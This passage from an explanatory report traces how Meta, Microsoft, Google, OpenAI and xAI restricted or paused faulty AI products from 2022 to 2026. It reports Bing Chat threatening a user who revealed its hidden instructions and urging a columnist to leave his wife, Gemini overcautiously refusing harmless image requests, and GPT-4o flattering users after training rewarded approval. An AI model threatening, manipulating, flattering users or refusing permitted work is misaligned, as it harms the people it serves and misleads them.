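The Next Web argued that Meta should never have marketed Galactica as a scientific tool, because language models are unsuited to tasks where accuracy matters. Black called Galactica dangerous. On this view, Meta corrected a mistake when it took the demo down.

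Lambert, who writes about language models, considers the backlash overblown and says that developers had not yet worked out what such demos should look like. Taylor agrees with him. Meta defended itself at the time by saying that it had labelled Galactica as research. Gizmodo reported that a spokesperson called it "not a source of truth" and said there were "no product plans". *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter in an AI newsletter, sided with the researchers but called for a fuller assessment of the risks before a public demo.

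The research label is a weaker defence than it first appears. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a popular website for writing scientific papers, to build Galactica in as a writing assistant, but Pineau told VentureBeat that helping people to write their papers was "not the intent". The launch post also listed the model's abilities without mentioning errors. The critics were right about the demo, although their best-known examples came from people testing it, not from readers it had deceived. Meta might have met most of the objections by lowering the temperature, turning off citations and putting a warning in the launch post. Those changes would have been a restriction and a capability pause, and there is no sign that Meta tried either before it closed the site.

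### ChatGPT and Llama

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, it gave fluent false answers, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement and called "challenging" to fix. The public responded differently to ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI kept it running.

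Pineau says that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores partly support her claim in the comparison with OPT, but they do not include ChatGPT. Even if she is right, Meta had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, so false references defeated its purpose. People could enjoy OpenAI's chatbot without relying on its facts. Taylor credits the chat format for much of ChatGPT's success. He also thinks that Meta's reputation after the 2016 US election counted against Galactica, and doubts that a better model would have saved it.

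Expectations and the company's reputation thus seem to have mattered more than the error rate. If an aviation authority found the same unsafe condition in two aircraft types, it would be expected to act on both, however popular one was with passengers.

When Meta released its next major language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get the weights. LeCun said this was because of the vitriol over Galactica. Within about a week, someone posted a download link for them on 4chan.

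## Why did Microsoft limit Bing Chat instead of switching it off?

In February 2023, Microsoft's new search chatbot threatened one user and urged another to leave his wife. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but capped the length of conversations, because the company believed that very long ones caused most of the trouble. Within five weeks, Microsoft had raised the cap from 5 exchanges to 20 without publishing any measurement of whether the problem was fixed.

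### The preview

Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of the new Bing on 7 February. It combined web search with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI did not release publicly until March. Microsoft let people in gradually from a waiting list, and in the first week it had testers in more than 169 countries.

Some users soon posted alarming replies from Bing. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who asked for showtimes for *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which was released in December 2022. Bing answered that the film was not out yet because the date was February 2022. When the user pointed out the mistake, Bing insisted that it was right ("Trust me on this one") and said it would end the chat unless the user apologised.

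Another user had tweeted about a trick for making the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Bing wrote to him that it could expose his personal information and "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree". The chatbot could only search the web and write replies, so it had no obvious way to do this, but a Microsoft product had still threatened a named person.

The best-known case was a two-hour conversation on 14 February with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Bing said it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose wrote that the exchange left him "deeply unsettled", according to Fortune (2023).

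Roose's conversation was certainly long. The *Avatar* dispute probably was not, since it began with Bing's answer to a simple question about showtimes.

### Microsoft's diagnosis

Microsoft gave its explanation the day after Roose's conversation, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. The company added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not see it.

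The way Bing worked makes this plausible. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures from April, the system sent the model four things each time a user wrote:

- the user's new message
- the recent conversation
- the top search results
- the metaprompt, a set of standing instructions about how to behave

The longer a conversation ran, the more of this material came from the conversation itself, including the model's earlier replies, while the standing instructions stayed the same length. One hostile or lovesick reply could therefore prompt another. But Microsoft did not publish the rate of bad replies in short and long sessions, so outsiders could not check whether the problem increased at 15 questions, or how sharply.

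### The cap of five turns

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn is one question from the user and one reply from Bing. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the conversation. The model then started again with no record of the earlier conversation.

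The session limit follows from the diagnosis. If old exchanges confuse the model, clearing them should help, and 5 turns is only a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. The daily limit is harder to explain this way, because a user could still hold ten full sessions a day, each starting afresh. Microsoft may have meant it to discourage people from probing the system for hours, but did not give a reason for it.

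In its notice of the cap, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Shortly before, a spokesperson had said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*).

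Neither figure matches the threshold of 15 questions, and Microsoft did not say whether it counted replies as messages. If it did, 15 questions would make about 30 messages, so between 1 and 10 percent of conversations were long enough to be at risk. If it counted only questions, the share was about 10 percent.

These figures show that a cap would inconvenience few people. They do not show that the fault was rare in absolute terms, because Bing had many users. *The New Bing and Edge*, a post by Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, reported more than 45 million chats in the first month, at roughly three per session. That is about 15 million sessions, and 1 percent of them would be 150,000. The figures also do not show how many of the long conversations went wrong.

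### Reasons to keep it running

Microsoft never explained publicly why it kept Bing Chat running after withdrawing Tay in 2016, but its posts suggest part of the answer. It thought it knew when Bing's fault appeared, and it could prevent those conditions with a simple limit, whereas it could not predict which of Tay's answers would be offensive. It also regarded the preview as a test, and wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post about the first increase in the limits, that it was testing in the open precisely to find unusual cases like these. Users seemed satisfied on the whole, and had given 71 percent of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up in the first week.

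Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that he called it critical to show people such tools early, "while still somewhat broken", because developers needed the feedback to get them right.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to keep Bing Chat running. Unlike Tay, which had been an experiment, Bing Chat was central to Microsoft's attempt to take search users from Google, which had just unveiled its own chatbot, Bard. Switching Bing Chat off in its second week would have been a public defeat. This motive probably mattered, though no document shows how much.

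Restricting Bing Chat was a reasonable first response to disturbing text in a limited preview. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, even Matsakis (2023), a critic of Microsoft's testing, did not think that companies must take down every chatbot that misbehaves. She wanted them to be much more open about the faults and how they had built the systems.

### From 5 turns to 30

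Microsoft began to loosen the cap after four days. Its executives announced most of the later changes in tweets, which the technology site Neowin followed closely.

- **21 February, 6 turns per session and 60 per day.** Microsoft wrote that users wanted longer chats back and that the new limits would cover the natural daily use of the vast majority. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gives the day.
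- **24 February, 6 and 100.** Mikhail Parakhin, the head of advertising and web services, announced the new daily limit. He said that longer sessions would have to wait for a new version of the prompt, "v96", which was due within a day or so, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).
- **4 March, 8 and 100.** Parakhin confirmed the change on Twitter. Microsoft did not promote it in a blog post or press release, Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) noted.
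- **7 March, 8 and 120.** Parakhin mentioned the new daily limit while apologising for an error that had briefly cut sessions back to 6 turns, as reported in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*.
- **8 March, 10 and 120.** Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no specifics, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).
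- **13 March, 15 and 150.** Mehdi's tweet, which Neowin (2023) reproduced, gave the new numbers and described a test of shorter, quicker replies.
- **25 March, 20 and 200.** The date comes from Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Michael Schechter, a Bing vice president, said that Microsoft was testing the limits over the weekend "to see how things go", according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. The company later made them permanent.
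- **1 June, 30 and 300.** Jordi Ribas, Bing's head of engineering and product, announced the increase as "good news", Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported.

None of these announcements included the rate of hostile or confused replies before and after a change. The figures Microsoft did give, in February, were about how long people wanted to talk, which shows demand for longer sessions but not whether they were safe.

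Microsoft changed the system as it raised the limits. Besides the new prompt, it let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers. In release notes from about the start of March, Microsoft also reported that it had improved behaviour that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". These changes may well have worked. By April the company could test this, because it was using a second AI system to play the part of a user and GPT-4 to label harmful content in the resulting conversations. It described this method in some detail but left out the results.

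The same April document makes the loosening harder to understand. Microsoft still listed the cap as its remedy for "conversational drift", its name for the trouble in long sessions, and said it was still evaluating other approaches. By then the cap was 20 turns, above the 15 questions at which the trouble was supposed to begin. Perhaps the new prompt had made longer sessions safe, or perhaps Microsoft had decided to tolerate some odd replies, but the public could not tell which.

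### Complaints from India in 2022

Users had complained about the chatbot before the preview opened. On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, and Roose's Bing had also called itself Sydney. According to Matsakis, another forum user wrote that the bot should be "either removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative did not seem to know what product they meant.

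Fortune (2023) found the exchange containing this warning still on the forum that February, and Willison (2023) linked to a surviving archived copy in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. He pointed out that the post was written a week before ChatGPT's release, so the user cannot have been imitating the later stories about Bing. Microsoft imposed the cap 86 days after that post and 10 days after launching the preview.

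The complaint does not clearly show what Microsoft knew. Parakhin tweeted on 19 February that Microsoft had run Sydney in several markets for a year and had received "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints. A few forum posts are easy to overlook, and nobody has produced evidence that senior managers had read them.

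Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", so the user may have been talking to a different model from the one in the preview. That would be only a partial defence, because similar behaviour in an older model was a reason to look for it in the new one.

Microsoft also said its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. But conversations with XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, had averaged about 23 exchanges, so the company had good reason to expect some people to talk to Bing for longer than a search requires.

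### Did OpenAI advise caution?

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to slow down when adding OpenAI's technology to Bing, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. OpenAI was reportedly concerned that Bing would use a version of GPT-4 that was still in development and might produce the kind of replies users later saw. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Both articles repeat the Journal's reporting, so they add no independent support. The claim is credible, but it is weaker evidence than the forum post, which anyone can read.

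A separate allegation concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body meant to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard second-hand that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval, according to the report as carried by the NZ Herald. A book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, tells the same story and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to a summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

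Microsoft wrote in a statement of its safety policies that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. The review could have come after the test in India, so this does not contradict Kokotajlo. If his account is right, the forum complaint may have concerned an early version of the model that Microsoft launched in February. But a missing approval is a failure of procedure, and neither Microsoft nor Kokotajlo claims that the board had examined the model and found it hostile.

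### An operating limit for a chatbot

The nearest equivalent in aviation is an operating limit, such as a maximum speed or altitude. When a flaw is dangerous only in certain circumstances, an authority can tighten the limits, for example by forbidding flight in icing conditions, and let the aircraft type keep flying while the manufacturer works on a repair. With its cap on Bing Chat, Microsoft similarly left the model in place but kept users away from the conditions in which it had seen the model fail.

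The cap was stronger than many such limits in that Microsoft's software enforced it, ending each session after the fifth turn. The FAA's directive of November 2018 had instead relied on 737 MAX pilots to recognise a fault and follow a procedure. The cap also applied to every user at once.

The limit was weaker as a fix for the fault, because it only covered failures that needed a long conversation. Bing could still get the year wrong in its first answer and argue about it in the next four. An operating limit also depends on knowing where the danger begins, and Microsoft had proposed the figure of 15 questions after a week of public use. An aviation authority would have asked for the data behind that number, and for more data before allowing each increase. Microsoft set the limit itself, judged its own repairs and decided when to raise the limit.

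Within weeks of imposing the cap, Microsoft added the chatbot to its Bing and Edge mobile apps and to Skype. Boeing had likewise kept delivering the MAX while its software fix was unfinished.

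## Why did Google stop Gemini from making images of people?

In February 2024, a year after Microsoft shortened conversations with Bing Chat, Google stopped its own chatbot, Gemini, from making any images of people but left its other functions running. Users had found that Gemini drew some of America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and that it often refused to draw white people. Google expected to restore the function within weeks, but paying subscribers waited six months and other users at least a year.

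### Three weeks in February

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The function was free and worked in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard's latest updates*. Users typed a description, and Imagen 2, an image model from the research division Google DeepMind, made the picture. Google had added safeguards against violent and sexual images, and filters against pictures of named people.

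The complaints spread in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He posted its results for requests such as "a Swedish woman", which seemed to show mostly or only people of colour. Other users then asked for historical figures. The results included a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gizmodo reported that Gemini sometimes refused requests for images of white people but fulfilled requests for images of Black people.

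Journalists reproduced some of these errors. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (Robertson, 21 February) reports that a request for a US senator from the 1800s returned, among others, what looked like Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. But a request for the Founding Fathers produced almost exclusively white men. The screenshots and tests show that the errors were easy to produce, but not how common they were in ordinary use.

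That afternoon Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said it was working to improve them immediately. The next morning, 22 February, it said it would pause images of people and "re-release an improved version soon", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The function had been public for 21 days.

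Google may have first tried blocking particular subjects. On 21 February, Gemini on a desktop computer refused Robertson's requests for images of German soldiers from the Nazi period and an American president from the 1800s. If these refusals were emergency blocks, they did not work well, because a colleague used the mobile app to get images showing the soldiers, one apparently Black and another Asian. Switching off all images of people was cruder, but it meant Google did not have to predict which requests would go wrong.

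### Too much variety and too much caution

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which named two faults.

One problem was how Google had tuned the function to show a range of people. Google has users all over the world, so it wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce people of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini varied people's appearance even when the historical context determined it, as with German soldiers in 1943, or when the user had specified it. Raghavan gave the example of "a white veterinarian with a dog", which he said should produce exactly that.

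Google meant the tuning to correct a known problem with image generators, which tend to exaggerate the stereotypes in the captioned pictures they learn from. Robertson cited a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced images of only white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced images of what looked like people of colour.

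Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote users' requests to make the results more diverse. OpenAI's ChatGPT had done the same with its image generator, DALL-E 3. A request for "a German soldier from 1943" might have reached the image model with an ethnicity added. Such an addition improves the results for "someone walking a dog" but can make the soldier historically inaccurate, so the system has to tell the two kinds of request apart, and Gemini often failed to.

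The other fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that "over time, the model became way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He did not explain what had changed over time. His account is also incomplete, because general caution about race should have blocked requests for Black people and white people equally often, but users reported more refusals for white people. Platformer also attributed these refusals to the rewriting of requests, which may be a more accurate explanation.

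Google said in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* that it had carried out "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" before the launch, meaning that testers had deliberately tried to make the model produce content it shouldn't. Yet Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Both statements can be true, because the launch post described a search for harmful content, such as violent, offensive and sexually explicit images. Testers looking for those have little reason to request a picture of a nineteenth-century senator. But ordinary users found the problem within three weeks, so a short list of historical requests would probably have exposed it before the launch.

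### What Google left running

The pause Google announced covered only images of people, although some news reports said the company had halted Gemini's image generation as a whole. Users could still chat with Gemini and ask it for pictures of other things.

Google did not withdraw the image model either. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search, the company's underlying AI models and its other products. He announced no change to ImageFX (an experimental image tool), Google's AI-assisted search or Vertex AI (a cloud service for businesses), all of which were also running Imagen 2 at the start of February.

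This was reasonable if the fault lay in what Gemini did to a request before passing it to Imagen 2. Albergotti (2024) took that view in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, attributing the problem to the software guardrails around the models. But Raghavan did not say whether the other products had similar tuning. An aviation authority that finds a faulty part in one aircraft type would want to know which other types use it.

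Gemini's written answers also caused trouble that week. When a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. Google left the text function on, and by the time NPR tried the question, Gemini answered that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Correcting individual answers is a weaker remedy than a pause because it doesn't prevent other bad answers. Pausing text, though, would have shut down the whole product, whereas Gemini could still work without pictures of people.

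A capability pause is therefore possible only if the faulty function can be separated from the rest. Aircraft can also sometimes fly with a broken system switched off, but only if the authority has agreed in advance that they can fly safely without it. Google had published no list of functions that Gemini could safely do without, and it decided in a day to stop Gemini from making images of people.

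The pause was also poorly documented. 9to5Google (2024) reported that anyone who asked for a picture of a person saw a message saying that Google expected the function "to return soon" and would announce its return in the release updates. Android Authority noticed that the release updates did not mention the pause, and more than a year later they still didn't. Google's *Release updates* (2025) lists the launch of image generation on 1 February 2024 and many later improvements to Gemini, but has no entry for 22 February.

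### Pichai's message to staff

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to employees about Gemini's images and text on the evening of 27 February. He said some of its responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable", and added that "we got it wrong". Google confirmed the message, which Albergotti published in full.

Pichai promised to make structural changes, revise product guidelines and improve how Google launches products. His list also included technical recommendations and "robust evals and red-teaming". (Evals, or evaluations, are standard tests for an AI system.) Most of these concern how Google prepares products for release, so he seems to have seen the failure as more than a badly tuned feature. He set no deadlines and did not say how anyone would know that Google had made the changes. He also reported "substantial improvement on a wide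 range of prompts" but gave no figures.

NPR described Pichai's message as a pledge to relaunch within weeks, but the published text contains no date. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working "for however long it takes".

### Was Gemini biased against white people?

Most of the pressure on Google came from the political right. Elon Musk, the owner of X, called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people. Robertson found that some accounts presented the images as part of a conspiracy, in at least one case with a coded antisemitic reference. House Republicans shared a New York Post cover about the controversy with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

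In early March the House Judiciary Committee (2024) announced that its chairman, Jim Jordan, had demanded documents from Google's parent company, Alphabet, about how it had created, trained and deployed Gemini. The committee was investigating whether the government had pressed technology companies to censor speech, and cited reporting that the White House may have influenced Gemini's development. Jordan made the demand nine days after the pause, so it cannot have caused the pause, and he did not ask for changes to the product.

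The critics had a good case about the results, because a service that draws Black people on request but refuses to draw white people treats requests differently by race, whatever its makers intended. Pichai conceded that Gemini had shown bias but did not say whom it favoured. Fortune (2024) nevertheless described his message as an admission of favouritism towards ethnic minorities.

Raghavan defended Google's intent, writing that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the tuning a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Albergotti also attributed the problem to a technical error in an attempt to reduce bias. This explanation is more convincing than the theory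 of a deliberate campaign, because a company that wanted to favour minorities would be unlikely to depict them as Nazi soldiers.

But Google had deliberately sought diverse images, and it kept that goal. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that the company would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests and adjust the tuning for historical ones. Some critics accepted this distinction, including one who had posted the images of German soldiers and called diversity a good thing "in certain cases".

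A tester can check a picture of a German soldier against the historical record. There is no such check for "an American woman", as Robertson pointed out, because a few invented portraits cannot represent everyone the phrase covers. Google therefore had to fix an error and choose a policy before restoring the function, and testing could not make everyone agree with the policy.

### A few weeks became six months

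Hassabis gave the most specific forecast on 26 February, when he told an audience in Barcelona that Google hoped to have the function back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). In mid-May a Google spokesperson confirmed that it was still off, as Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn’t fixed Gemini’s biased image generator* (2024) reported. Google announced its return on 28 August, after a pause of 188 days, about nine times as long as the function had been available before it.

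Google never explained the delay. The repair may have been harder than Hassabis thought. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, had told Platformer in February that the problem was solvable but would take "a lot of work". He said Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Training a model on more varied pictures would reduce the need to alter requests, but collecting such pictures is slow and expensive. Adobe had paid photographers to take thousands of such pictures for its image generator.

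Google introduced a new image model, Imagen 3, in May and then offered it to selected business customers through Vertex AI, advertising photorealistic people as one of its features, according to VentureBeat. The company was therefore willing to let some businesses make images of people while the app's users waited.

The pause also did Google little harm. While it lasted, the company gave Gemini's subscribers a more capable language model, brought the mobile app to much of Europe and opened the chatbot to teenagers in more countries. Long conversations were part of Bing Chat's appeal, and Microsoft had begun to loosen its cap on their length after four days. Google had less reason to hurry, and restoring the feature too early could have revived the controversy. For people who wanted to make images of people, though, a pause with no deadline was little different from a permanent withdrawal.

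### The terms of the return

The restored function ran on Imagen 3. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it would offer an early version over the following days, in English only, to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Google would not support photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

None of these limits dealt with the faults that led to the pause. Google had already filtered out named people and tried to limit violent and sexual images at the original launch, and it now announced no special rule for historical scenes. Restricting the feature to a smaller group of users probably helped most, since it gave Google a chance to find remaining errors before millions of people could look for them.

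In February Raghavan promised to improve the function "significantly" and said the work would include "extensive testing". In August Google reported technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles", but it published no results and mentioned no outside testing. It therefore gave no figures for how often Gemini depicted people in historical scenes correctly or how often it refused harmless requests, which would have directly addressed Raghavan's diagnosis. The release of a new model did not show that the faults were fixed, because Raghavan had blamed the tuning of the Gemini function and Google did not say how it had changed that tuning. Google did warn that not every image would be perfect.

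On 9 October, six weeks after the announcement, Google posted the promised notice in its release updates, listing images of people as a new benefit for Gemini Advanced subscribers. An entry for business customers followed on 21 October. Free users still saw a message inviting them to subscribe. In late February 2025, Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the function had begun to work on some free accounts, a year after Google removed it.

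## Have companies acted the same way since 2025?

Since 2025, companies have mostly handled faulty AI products as Microsoft, Meta and Google did earlier, acting on their own authority after public complaints and judging their own repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a flattering version of ChatGPT's default model with an earlier one. That July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suspended the public replies of its chatbot Grok, and in July 2026 Meta dropped an image feature three days after launching it. In 2026 OpenAI also paused the training of unreleased models, which none of the companies had done in the earlier cases.

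### What the GPT-4o update changed

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised nearly any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

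On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the company updates GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

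The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval makes up a quarter of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7 to 6. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

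The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the trouble.

### The tests it passed and the warning OpenAI discounted

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

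The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A more flattering model would therefore tend to look better in the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new version before launch, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back over these concerns, but released it because the users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

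OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o is easier to excuse than the FAA's decision to keep the 737 MAX flying, because the FAA had a forecast of 15 crashes and OpenAI had only a vague unease. But OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time and had no test for it.

### How the rollback worked

OpenAI watched the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly, but it left the retrained model in place.

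On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On 29 April, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

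A company can roll back a product only if it has an earlier version that people found acceptable. Microsoft had none for Tay, which failed on its first day. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, so it could go back one step and lose little. However, the older version may have a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI said only that the restored model was more balanced, and it kept working on fixes.

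OpenAI also changed how it decides on a release. It promised to block a launch over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It began adding a test for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations, since it had not announced the April update in advance. These were sensible responses to what had gone wrong, but OpenAI would still decide how much unease among testers was enough to stop a launch.

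### Grok's replies on X

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Grok answers users publicly from its own account on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind that account. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI suspended Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July. People could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, so this was a capability pause and not a withdrawal. The company's first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted, said that it was deleting the posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

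The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming the users who had provoked its responses. Microsoft had said much the same about Tay.

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the code change had brought back a set of discarded instructions. These made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X even when they were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The apology, part of which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduced, described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

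Musk seemed to disagree on the same day. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model itself. He may have been writing about the general difficulty of setting Grok's politics rather than the events of 8 July. Both accounts may also be partly right, because an instruction to copy extremists does more damage in a model that is easily steered.

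The difference affects whether xAI suspended enough of its service. If the old instructions were the only cause, it was enough to suspend the public replies while engineers removed those instructions. If the model was also at fault, the private chatbot, which xAI left running, may have had the same weakness.

xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the system around them and brought Grok back to X after the suspension, whereas Tay never returned. In January 2026 xAI also limited Grok's image generation.

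### Meta's Instagram feature

Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant, on 7 July 2026. One feature let users enter the name of any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures of that person. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* explains that Meta turned this on by default for public accounts. Meta did not notify the people in the pictures, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

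The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA also criticised it, according to *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) by the law firm CMS.

Meta removed the feature on 10 July, about 77 hours after announcing it. In a note at the top of its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Google had used almost the same phrase about Gemini's images.

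The Instagram function did what Meta had designed it to do, unlike GPT-4o and Grok, which had behaved in ways their makers did not intend. The objection was to the design itself. Meta could have met the main complaint by keeping the function and asking account holders for permission first, but it ended the function and named no conditions for bringing it back.

Muse Image stayed available, and Meta went ahead with plans to offer it to advertisers. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the generator also accepts photos as input, so a determined user could probably still save a picture from a public account and upload it. Removing the function made such images less convenient to produce, and Meta no longer invited users to make them.

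### OpenAI pauses its training

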